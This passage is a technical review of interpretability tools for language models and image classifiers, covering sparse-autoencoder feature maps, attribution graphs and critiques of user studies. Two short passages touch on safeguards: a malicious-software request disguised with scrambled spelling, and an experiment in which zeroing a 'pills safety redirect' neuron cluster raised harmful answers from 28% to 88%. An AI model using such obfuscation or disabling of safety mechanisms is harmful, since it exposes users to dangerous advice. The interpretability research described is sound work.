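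To let the user zoom in, the program also assigns every item to a single landmark, usually a close neighbour. When the user selects some landmarks, the program makes a new projection of the items assigned to them. Items that were already on the screen start from their old positions and move only a hundredth as far as normal at each step, which keeps the picture recognisable.

Holding items in place makes the layout less accurate. Marcílio-Jr and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing distances on the screen with distances along the links between neighbours in the original data. On full datasets, the scores rose when they let the items move freely. They compared HUMAP with an older method, HSNE, on pictures of digits and clothes, simulated data and single cells. HUMAP kept its layout more consistent between levels, but HSNE preserved more of the nearest neighbours in the cell data. They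 did not test whether a consistent layout helps people, leaving that to future user studies.

Choosing landmarks by random walk puts rare features at a disadvantage. Each feature links to its nearest neighbours, but they may not link back. No walk can reach a feature that is not among any other feature's nearest neighbours, so such a feature has almost no chance of becoming a landmark. It will be missing from the overview until the user opens the landmark it belongs to. A small group of features that are one another's nearest neighbours has a better chance, because walks that start in the group tend to end there.

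The distance formula also makes small groups look farther apart. If two landmarks have the same 4 items and the largest set has 40, their distance is 1 − 4/40 = 0.9, so they look less alike than the earlier pair, which shared only 12 of its items. UMAP partly compensates by adjusting for local differences in distance, but the effect is still a reason for caution when a specialised landmark appears to stand alone.

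### Concept Explorer on 36,864 features

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* demonstrates the tool on an SAE with 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open language model. The researchers ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and kept the 16 passages that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-5-mini wrote a short explanation from these passages, and an embedding model turned each explanation into a vector for HUMAP.

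The overview showed several clusters, including one for punctuation. That cluster contained one feature for full stops and ellipses at the ends of sentences and another for a wider range of sentence boundaries. Focusing on a small region within it revealed a rarer feature for dashes and list markers.

In another part of the map, a single landmark represented 20 features for symbols and markers. When projected separately, these features split into programming tokens and symbols on the left, list separators at the bottom right, and placeholder markers at the top right. The placeholder group included explanations about double angle brackets and Java annotations such as "@Override".

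Some of these explanations may describe the researchers' own prompt. To show GPT-5-mini which token had activated a feature, the researchers put that token in double angle brackets. Several explanations mention the brackets as if they were part of the original text. The explanation for feature 9529, for example, refers to interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". An embedding model will put explanations like this close together even if the features' only connection is that GPT-5-mini misunderstood the marking. The researchers could check for this by using a different marking, such as asterisks, and seeing whether the new explanations still group together.

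Concept Explorer offers three clues for finding rare concepts: distance from dense groups, the number of features a landmark represents, and the similarity of explanations. All three depend on the explanations, so "rare" means that few other features have a similar explanation. A feature could have an unusual explanation and still be active in one of every ten sentences. The activation rate would show directly how rarely a feature is active, as it does in SAEfarer.

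The demonstration is a single use case by the tool's designers, with no other users. It shows that they could find coherent groups in a large collection, but not how many they missed or how often the groups match what the features do.

### Showing only chosen concepts

Yan and colleagues question the value of mapping all the features, since many are low quality or respond to several unrelated things. In their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, users instead load a list of concepts and see only the features that match them. One list has 1,448 concepts, mostly everyday things, in 53 categories such as mammals and food. The other has 1,683 academic subjects in eight disciplines. By default, a feature appears if the similarity between its explanation and a concept is above 0.5, but users can change this threshold.

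Yan and colleagues applied the tool to SAEs with about 65,000 features for each of Gemma-2-2b's 26 layers, or 1.7 million in total. A bar chart shows how many of the concepts have a matching feature in each layer. When the user opens a layer, the program arranges the matching features by their directions in activation space, using UMAP and the ball mapper graph. Explanations determine which features appear and how they are coloured, but not their positions.

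Because of this, the layout can reveal problems with the explanations. When Yan and colleagues searched for "fox", they consistently got features about Fox News, and the nearest feature was one for wolves. If the "Fox News" feature responded only to the television channel, its neighbours would probably be about news. The feature may also respond to the animal, in which case its explanation is too narrow, or the model's representation of the word may include some of the animal's meaning wherever the word is used. Testing the feature on a sentence about a fox in the woods would help to distinguish these possibilities. On a map of explanations, the Fox News feature would probably be among other news features, and the user would have no reason to doubt its explanation.

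The tool can also suggest how the model's organisation changes with depth. Features for food and electronic devices are mixed in the first layer and mostly separate in the last. This may well reflect how the model works, but the program chose the features based on their explanations, so poorer explanations in the early layers would also make the categories look mixed.

The concept list limits what a user can find. A list of animals, foods and household objects will not lead anyone to features for list separators or sentence endings, which Concept Explorer's designers found without searching for them. Lowering the threshold below 0.5 would return more distant matches for the listed concepts but would not add new concepts.

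### When the explanation is wrong

ConceptViz and Concept Explorer both arrange features by the text of their explanations. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* describes its map as showing the structure of the activations, but HUMAP computes the map from only the embedded explanations. As a result, two features with almost identical directions can appear far apart if one has a wrong explanation, and two unrelated features can appear side by side if the labelling model described them in similar words.

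*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives examples of mistakes that would cause this. One feature's explanation was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. On a map of explanations, it would be among the grammar features, and a search for film titles would probably miss it. Neuronpedia described another feature as being about web development instructions, whereas *SAEExplainer* identified it as specific to the programming language Dart. Its position on the map would be roughly right, but someone looking for Dart would have to open many web development features to find it. In both cases, new texts written to fit the original explanation did not activate the feature.

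Better zooming or clustering can't correct these errors, because the text that goes into the map is already wrong. Having people rewrite the explanations may not be enough either. In a test described in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, explanations by human experts using Neuronpedia scored 58%, compared with 84% for a standard automatic method. According to the post, this is weak evidence that the features themselves may be the limiting factor.

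Kim and colleagues designed a tool, also called DECODE, to find features with unreliable explanations. Three language models each explain every feature, and three different measures score the explanations. Disagreement is a sign that something may be wrong. A researcher then compares the explanations with the activating texts and assigns the feature to one of five categories:

- **Well-explained:** the explanations match the pattern in the texts.
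- **Missed syntax:** they overlook something about form, such as a shared part of a word.
- **Missed context:** they overlook a shared topic or tone.
- **Noisy activation:** the texts have no common pattern.
- **Incoherent splitting:** two features divide one concept arbitrarily, for example by each responding to a random selection of mathematical terms.

A new explanation could capture syntax or context that the old one missed, but it wouldn't fix noise or incoherent feature splitting, which come from the SAE. Because 16,384 features are too many to judge by hand, a classifier learns from the researcher's decisions and labels the rest. The program suggests which features to judge next, starting with typical ones and then moving to those where the classifier's predictions are uncertain or conflict.

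Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they can share the same biases. For instance, all three might miss a spelling pattern and agree on a wrong explanation based on topic. Kim and colleagues added the three scoring measures partly for this reason, though these also rely on language models. They also tried the tool in a case study with three experts, but the features have no known correct explanations, so the labels can be shown only to agree with the experts' judgements.

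### What each approach can discover

The methods differ in what the user has to know beforehand and in which features they are likely to miss.

| Method | Starting point | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept search (ConceptViz) | A word or phrase | Features with similar explanations, in any layer | Features with wrong explanations, and concepts nobody thinks to enter |
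| Prompt search | A text about the concept | Features active on that text, whatever their explanations | Features that need a different context |
| Error ranking (SAEfarer) | A type of mistake | Features that accompany the mistake, including unexpected ones | Features unrelated to the classes, and rare ones if the user filters by activation rate |
| Coarse-to-fine map (Concept Explorer) | No query | Unexpected families of similar explanations | Isolated features, and families whose explanations don't reveal the connection |
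| Curated concepts (SAE Semantic Explorer) | A list of concepts | How the directions of matching features relate | Everything outside the list |

Concept search and prompt search work well together because they fail for different reasons. If a feature activates strongly on several texts about film titles but doesn't appear in a search for "film titles", its explanation is probably wrong or too vague. If a feature appears in the search but stays inactive on all the texts, its explanation may be too broad, or the texts may lack the context that activates it.

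Error ranking is the only one of these methods that starts from the model's mistakes, which makes it the most useful for a developer with a faulty classifier. But it requires texts with known correct classes, and an open-ended language model has no confusion matrix. A developer could instead grade the model's answers and rank features by how often they are active in the bad ones. Long answers would distort this ranking, because they contain more tokens and so activate more features, whatever their quality.

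To estimate how common a type of feature is, the user needs a random sample, because every method in the table steers them towards particular features. If they open 100 randomly chosen features and find none with a misleading explanation, the true share is probably below 3%. If they find 20, about a fifth of the features on a map of explanations are probably misplaced.

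## Graphs of how a language model reaches one answer

A prompt attribution graph shows how features act together to produce one output token for one prompt. Search tools can find a relevant feature, but they don't show these interactions. The graph's nodes include the features that were active while the model processed the prompt, and its edges show how strongly each one raised or lowered the activation of later ones. Anthropic introduced interactive graphs of this kind in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey, et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

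Every step in a prompt attribution graph comes from the same run of the model, whereas Summit's class attribution graphs combine many images. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call prompt attribution graphs "execution traces". The drawback is that each graph describes only one run. For example, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it can't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

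### How the program builds a graph

The program first replaces part of the model. Language models of this type have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's vector separately. A cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With *x<sup>ℓ</sup>* for the residual stream at layer *ℓ*, *a<sup>ℓ</sup>* for the feature activations and *ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup>* for the reconstructed MLP output:

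$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues also trained a transcoder with 10 million features for a small research model with 18 layers. When they substituted it for the MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, all of which the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

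To close this gap, the program builds a version of the replacement for each prompt. It adds error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and it copies the attention patterns from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly. This match is not evidence that the features work the way the original layers do, because the program has corrected every difference.

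With the attention patterns and a few other quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of the source and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is its effect on the target per unit of activation. Suppose a feature for Texas receives 3 from a feature for Dallas, −0.5 from a feature for another state and 1.5 from an error node. Its total input is 4. A user can look up what the first two sources respond to, but the graph gives only the size of the third.

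### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, the program estimates how much each node influences the output through all possible paths. It ignores the signs of the edges and scales those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* now stands for the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

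The program ignores signs when it calculates shares, so if the output receives 6 from a "say Austin" feature and −2 from another feature, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If a Texas feature supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", its influence through that path is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Because signs are ignored, pruning can keep a feature that suppresses the answer, whereas Summit drops negative contributions. But two strong inputs that cancel each other out will also both look important.

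By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the rest. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically reduces the nodes by a factor of 10 and the edges by a factor of 500, which often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They varied the threshold on a short prompt that asks the model to complete an invented acronym:

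| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from non-error nodes that remain in the graph. A graph of 27 nodes is much easier to take in than one of 236, but it leaves far more unexplained.

Graph size also depends on the model and the task. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same approach to an image generator. With the same two thresholds, its pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for features in the part of the network that processes the image and 493 for those in the part that processes the text.

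### The interface and its open-source version

The interface arranges the nodes by token from left to right and by layer from bottom to top. The user can point at a node or click it to see its connections and its feature page. Holding a key while clicking pins the node to a separate, smaller graph, where the user can combine pinned nodes into groups, called supernodes, and label them. Analysts often start from the output and work backwards through the strongest inputs. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw data "not particularly useful on its own" and consider the interface one of their most important contributions. They warn, however, that it takes time to learn.

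Anthropic later announced an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, developed by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. According to its PyPI page, the library lets users compute a graph, annotate it in the browser with the original papers' interface, and set features to new values to see how the output changes. Users can also generate graphs on Neuronpedia without their own hardware, and had generated more than 7,000 by the time of the joint review. The library first supported two small models, Gemma-2-2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama, and later added Qwen3-4B. The public interface is simpler than Anthropic's internal one, which has additional analysis tools.

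### From Dallas to Austin

In the best-known example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

Lindsey and colleagues looked at the pages for the features in the pruned graph and grouped features with related roles. One group contained features for Dallas and another contained features for Texas. Other groups, such as "say a capital" and "say Austin", contained features that promote particular words. One feature in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in the state. They included it because only its connection with Texas mattered for this prompt.

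The simplified diagram has two main routes. One leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and the other leads from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". Dallas features also connect directly to Austin features, which suggests that the model uses both the two-step route through "Texas" and a shortcut.

To test the diagram, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

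They then built a graph for the same question about Oakland and took the California features from it. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the inhibition results, because damaging an important part of the model could produce many wrong answers, whereas the diagram predicted this one.

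Some of the other results were almost certain in advance because the researchers use constrained patching, which changes a feature's contribution over a range of layers and holds the MLP outputs there at the altered values. Ameisen and colleagues explain that this nearly guarantees the direct effects shown in the graph. If A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A will almost automatically weaken B, so the more informative result is whether C and the output also change.

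The researchers also needed strong interventions to change the output. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activations, and for some replacements that were not US states, they had to activate the new features more strongly than for California. The Sacramento result shows that the model can use a state to choose a capital, but not how much of the original answer came from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut.

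Other models give similar graphs. On a similar prompt, Gemma-2-2B activates Texas features before "say Austin" features, and it also has shortcuts. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the question in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. When they set a group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma", perhaps the start of "Oklahoma City", rose to 22.1%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, so either the group missed some of the relevant neurons or the model had another route to the answer.

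### How much depends on the analyst

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They describe the published examples as success cases. When the method works, a trained analyst can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, but follow-up tests can take longer.

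Grouping features takes judgement because they can be similar in several ways. In the example of the invented acronym "NDAG" (National Digital Analytics Group), three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues combined them because only the word's first letter mattered. For a prompt about digital cameras, the same features might belong in separate groups. The researchers grouped features by the texts that activate them, the words they promote or their connections, depending on the claim they wanted to make. They also tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed.

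Two analysts could therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph. With the Dallas prompt, one might put the law and government feature in the Texas group. Another might put it in a group for state government and conclude that the model uses the idea of government to get from a state to its capital. Inhibiting the whole Texas group would not show who was right, because both analysts would expect the answer to change. They would have to inhibit the disputed feature on its own, and even then a weak effect might only mean that other features had the same effect on the answer.

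The analyst also decides what to leave out, and often omits features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those indicating that an addition problem is about numbers. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, and left readers to judge whether the groups made sense. Lindsey and colleagues, however, chose their groups and labels before running the interventions, so they could not adjust a group to fit its result.

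Feature labels can be wrong even when the task is simple. For two-digit addition, the researchers could plot a feature's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, which shows exactly what the feature does within that task. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels based on example texts alone. For instance, the researchers had labeled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most features have no such plot, so similar mistakes elsewhere would be harder to find.

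### What error nodes and fixed attention hide

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an analyst who traces a path back to one can go no further. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score measures the share of influence that traces back to the words of the prompt. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, it was only 0.37, even though the completeness scores were similar (0.80 and 0.78). A graph can thus account for most of the input to its important nodes while many of its paths still trace back to error nodes instead of the prompt.

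Unusual text makes the problem worse. In one example, someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

The graph also takes the attention patterns as given. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain the more interesting part, which is why the model attended to that name. Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from three options for the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter of the correct option but not how it had identified that option. The joint review mentions an extension that includes attention computations, and Anthropic's *HeadVis*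 display covers attention heads separately.

By default, the graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for familiar names can suppress features for being unable to answer a question. The model may wrongly give a confident answer because a "can't answer" feature did not activate. To find such features, the researchers compared prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", a comparison that a single graph does not provide.

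### Does the graph match the model?

A replacement can reproduce a layer's output but compute it differently from the original. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", graphs from separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated features, which made the graph shorter and easier to read but hid this interaction. If the original model has the same chain, the cross-layer transcoder's graph is less faithful to it than the graphs from separate transcoders.

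In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence computed from the graphs. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72. Some of this agreement may come from the method itself, because constrained patching nearly guarantees direct effects.

In another test, they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The two sets of changes differed more with each further layer, especially in size. An analyst therefore has more reason to trust a link between features a layer or two apart than a chain that runs through most of the model.

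Arora and colleagues built their graph from the model's own neurons, which avoids the transcoder's reconstruction errors. But their method still approximates the effects between neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons on automatic measures of interpretability. Arora and colleagues cite their own newer work, in which neuron graphs were about as sparse as SAE graphs, but people may not be able to understand the nodes even in a sparse graph.

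### Automating the groups and labels

Language models can now do much of the grouping and labelling. ADAG, the system that Arora and colleagues built, starts from a set of related prompts. For each neuron, it computes how much each input word contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. It compares two neurons on both measures by cosine similarity, sets negative values to zero, and combines the two similarities *u* and *v* using the harmonic mean:

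$$\frac{2uv}{u + v}.$$

If two neurons respond to mostly the same words (*u* = 0.9) but have different effects on the output (*v* = 0.1), the result is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If their effects are opposite, the result is 0. The program averages the results over the prompts, clusters the neurons, and has language models describe each cluster. A researcher still chooses the number of clusters, which was 64 for the questions about capitals. With fewer clusters, "Dallas" and "Texas" might share a cluster, and the two steps would look like one.

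Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes made Llama give dangerous advice about taking leftover pills. One cluster, labelled "pills safety redirect", seemed to suppress such advice. Setting it to zero raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, which supports the label. But 21% of the answers became incoherent, so the cluster probably affects more than safety.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features into supernodes by how they respond to a set of related prompts, and Neuronpedia can display and pin these supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler approach on Gemma-2-2B in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. GPT-5 mini describes each feature, groups the 50 most influential ones, assigns the rest in batches and then revises the groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features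 and 60 cents for one of about 585.

They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the group's feature out of ten feature descriptions. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activate the group's features.

| Who made the groups | Features grouped per graph | Correct feature | Correct texts |
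|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, whole graph | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours GPT-5 mini because the model formed its groups by reading feature descriptions like those in the test. A person who grouped the "digital" features because the word starts with D would probably score badly, even though that grouping explains the acronym better. The difference almost disappears in the second test, which is fairer in this respect. Neither test measures whether a diagram correctly describes the computation.

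A harder check used 100 two-step questions about capitals, where the researchers knew the intermediate state or country to expect. The program found a group of features for that state or country in 97 cases. In two of the others, it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in one, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The program did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. It does not use each feature's layer, position in the text or connections, all of which a human analyst can use.

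Patel and colleagues also used the program to search 1,000 Wikipedia snippets for interesting graphs. A language model narrowed these down to ten, and the researchers found two interesting. In one, Gemma predicted "Fork" after text saying that a highway "begins to follow the North". Several groups related to rivers were active, although the text did not mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features might only have helped to predict "Fork". To distinguish the two explanations, someone could supply the word "Fork", suppress the earlier river features and see whether the model still continues with a river.

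## What user studies of the tools measured

Most of the findings in the earlier sections come from people who built a tool, knew how its display worked and could choose which examples to publish. In a user study, other people use the tool. Some studies collect their opinions after an hour of use, and others score their answers. Several well-known tools have no user study.

The table compares nine evaluations. ConceptExplainer groups image patches into concepts, such as stripes, and estimates how much each concept influences an image classifier. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) compared a static map with LAPEX, which can generate new images from any position on a map of existing ones.

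| Tool | Participants | Task | Baseline | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | None | Scenarios by the designers | None | None | Findings about single classes |
| Concept Explorer | None | One use case by the designers | None | None | Coherent groups of features |
| Embedding Atlas | None | Drawing synthetic points | None | Frames per second | 60 with 4 million points |
| ConceptExplainer | 9 graduate students and 1 analyst, all new to the method | Three set tasks, then free use | None | Ratings and comments | Mostly positive |
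| SAEfarer | 5 doctoral students who study interpretability | 30 minutes of free use | None | Usability score, interviews | 79 out of 100 |
| ConceptViz | 12 students from a local university | One set task, one open task | None | Ten ratings, interviews | 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 |
| ChannelExplorer | 9 graduate students, with a designer leading each session | Finding confusable classes and weak layers | None | Participants' answers | Agreement on the classes, not on the layers |
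| Embedding Comparator | 15 people with experience of embeddings | Comparing old and recent word vectors | A notebook with code | Number and speed of insights | 10.7 insights against 4.1 |
| LAPEX | 16 researchers from the designers' own institute | Four questions about an image classifier | A static t-SNE map | Scores, ratings, comments | Higher scores on one of three scored tasks |

### Demonstrations without other users

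The designers of Summit and Concept Explorer demonstrated their tools with their own findings, and Ren and colleagues measured only how fast Embedding Atlas runs. One example, if the finding is true, is enough to show that a tool can lead to a true finding, but it doesn't show how often the tool does so, because readers don't see the unsuccessful attempts. If one exploration in ten produces something convincing, designers who try 30 will have about three examples to publish.

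*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman's review of 52 visual tools for machine learning, found that papers usually showed one to three successful examples and generally did not explain how they had chosen them. LSTMVis was an exception. Its designers wrote that they had explored many possible analyses before selecting the ones they described, but they did not make clear whether they had needed to explore that many to find good examples.

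Many papers used datasets that other researchers had already studied thoroughly, and counted it a success when the new tool showed a known pattern. This is a reasonable first check, since a tool that hid well-known patterns would be of little use. But designers who already know the pattern can adjust the display until it appears, and a tool that suits one familiar pattern may not reveal an unfamiliar one.

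Claims from scenarios can also come to seem better established as other people repeat them. The review describes Summit's bear example as a case where an analyst verifies that a network tells black and brown bears apart by colour. Summit's designers only suggested this, and their graphs support it weakly.

### A comparison with a static map

LAPEX starts from the same kind of scatterplot as the Embedding Projector. It adds images generated by a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to turn such lists back into images. The user can pick any position on the scatterplot, even one with no data point, and see the image that the autoencoder generates for it. A separate classifier, the model under study, then labels this image and gives its confidence. The user can also move a slider between two positions to watch one image gradually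 turn into another and see where the label changes.

Vanbrabant and colleagues recruited 16 people with a background in computer science. Each of them used LAPEX with one set of small greyscale images and a static t-SNE map with another. One set contained handwritten digits and the other contained items of clothing. Half the participants started with LAPEX and half with the static map. The sessions lasted 98 minutes on average and included four main tasks:

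- **Boundary:** draw the line between two classes and explain why it lies there. The scores did not differ significantly.
- **Counterfactual:** say what would have to change in an image for the classifier to switch to another class. Participants scored 90% with LAPEX and 63% with the static map.
- **Similarity:** rank three pairs of classes from most to least similar. The scores did not differ significantly.
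- **Trust:** rank three regions of the map by how far to trust the classifier there. Nine participants gave an empty region a higher rank with LAPEX.

The counterfactual result is the best evidence for the tool. It is plausible because the slider, unlike the static map, shows the changes that the question is about. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 to 52 percentage points, so the benefit could be slight or very large. With three scored tasks, chance alone would produce at least one difference this convincing about one time in 12. Vanbrabant and colleagues also note that 16 people were too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

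The similarity task was probably too hard on the digits. Participants got 0.25 for each pair of ranks in the right order, plus another 0.25 if the whole ranking was correct. Ranking the three pairs at random would give a median score of 0.375, which was also the participants' median on the digits. Their median on clothing was 0.75. If most participants were guessing on the digits, the task could not show which interface was better there.

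The scores on the boundary task do not establish the claim, made in the paper's design guidelines, that participants did better with the static map. There is better evidence that the map made them more confident. Among the eight who used the static map second, median confidence was 5 out of 5 with it and 4 with LAPEX. The researchers attribute this to the clearer boundaries in t-SNE, and warn that such boundaries can make people overconfident. Their warning fits the evidence that t-SNE exaggerates the gaps between clusters.

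Another possible reason is that the two maps displayed different data. The static map arranged images by the activations in the classifier's output layer, where a well-trained classifier should separate the classes. LAPEX arranged them by the autoencoder's numbers, which describe what the images look like and don't depend on the classifier. The interfaces differed in their data and layout method as well as in what users could do. Vanbrabant and colleagues argue that these differences were hard to avoid, since t-SNE cannot turn a position back into an image. But they could have tested the effect of the generated images more directly by giving one group the LAPEX map with image generation switched off.

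In the trust task, participants ranked three regions, one with no real images, one with overlapping classes and one with a single class. With LAPEX, five participants moved the empty region above the overlapping one, and four moved it above the region with a single class. The classifier had labelled the generated images in the empty region with high confidence, and people seem to have treated this as a reason to trust it. This is risky because a classifier can be confident about an image unlike anything in its training data and still be wrong. Each participant ranked regions for a different set of images with each interface, which could explain some of the changes, but one participant said that the generated images had changed their answer. The researchers recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far they are from the nearest real one.

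### Studies of a single component

Some studies test a component of a tool instead of the whole interface. NeuroCartography's large-scale evaluation with crowdworkers, for example, tested only its groups of channels. The favourable results support the grouping method, which every user of the tool depends on, but the crowdworkers were not trying to understand a class or explain a prediction.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes writing the explanations on feature pages in a structured language, similar to the patterns programmers use to search text, instead of in ordinary sentences. In its user study, each participant received three explanations in each format and, for each one, wrote phrases that matched it and counterfactual phrases that did not. This tests understanding more directly than a rating does, because people who misread an explanation are likely to write the wrong phrases even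 if they found it clear.

The researchers chose only features that had accurate explanations in both formats, and showed participants different features in each format so that they could not reuse what they had learned. Both choices make sense for comparing formats, but the first means that the study does not cover wrong explanations, which cause many of the problems with feature search. A similar study could show some wrong explanations alongside the top-activating examples and count how many participants noticed the conflict.

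### What ratings measure

Li and colleagues evaluated ConceptViz with 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science who had taken part in research on language models. Three had worked on explaining AI systems. After 20 minutes of instruction, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to find and test a feature for a topic of their choice. They then answered ten questions about the tool. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the tool again, and nobody rated any item below 3.

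The ratings are too similar to show which parts of the tool worked best. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is four points when summed across all 12 participants, and two of them could have produced it by each changing one answer from 5 to 3. The ratings also lack a baseline. The same students might also have given Neuronpedia's ordinary search a 4.5 after using it for 20 minutes.

Li and colleagues do not report how many participants succeeded at the task. There may be no single correct answer among about 426,000 features, but they could have reported how many participants chose the same feature. They could also have tested each chosen feature on new sentences, some expressing sadness, anger or fear and others neutral. If most of the features activated only on the emotional sentences, that would be good evidence that the search works.

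SAEfarer's designers used a standard questionnaire, so the tool's score is easier to compare with those of other software. The five participants gave it 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75, for an average of 79. Even if they were a random sample of the tool's likely users, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70 to 88. The scores suggest that similar people would not find the interface seriously frustrating, but not that they would interpret it correctly.

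Participants' ratings in Vanbrabant and colleagues' LAPEX study gave little sign that the tool helped with counterfactuals. Participants scored much higher on the counterfactual task with LAPEX than with the static map, but their confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between the two interfaces. On a scale from 0 to 1, median satisfaction was 0.74 for LAPEX and 0.76 for the static map, and median trust was 0.83 for LAPEX and 0.81 for the static map.

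Ratings can also depend on what people have used before. Participants who started with LAPEX tended to trust the static map less afterwards, and several said they missed being able to morph one image into another. Those who started with the static map had not yet used LAPEX. Participants in a study of a single tool also have no alternative to compare it with, which may partly explain high ratings.

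### What people say and do while using a tool

Kerrigan and colleagues learned more from their interviews than from the usability score. Each doctoral student joined a two-hour video call that began with a tutorial and practice questions to check whether they could read the displays. The student then spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier, looking for relationships between features and the model's predictions or mistakes, and answered questions about the experience.

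The students generally found the feature rankings useful, but it wasn't obvious to them how to rank by error rate. Many wanted to see whole articles. Some had found features with high error rates where the model's "mistakes" looked reasonable, and they could not tell from a short snippet whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. Most wanted to see all the features active on one text, and three wanted to search for features by the words that activate them.

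Some participants also had doubts about the SAEs themselves. They found features that had no clear meaning or whose behaviour they could not reproduce with their own test sentences. One, who did not consider the SAEs very good, thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". The designers responded by proposing changes to the size, sparsity and training of the SAEs, which a high score for ease of use would not have prompted.

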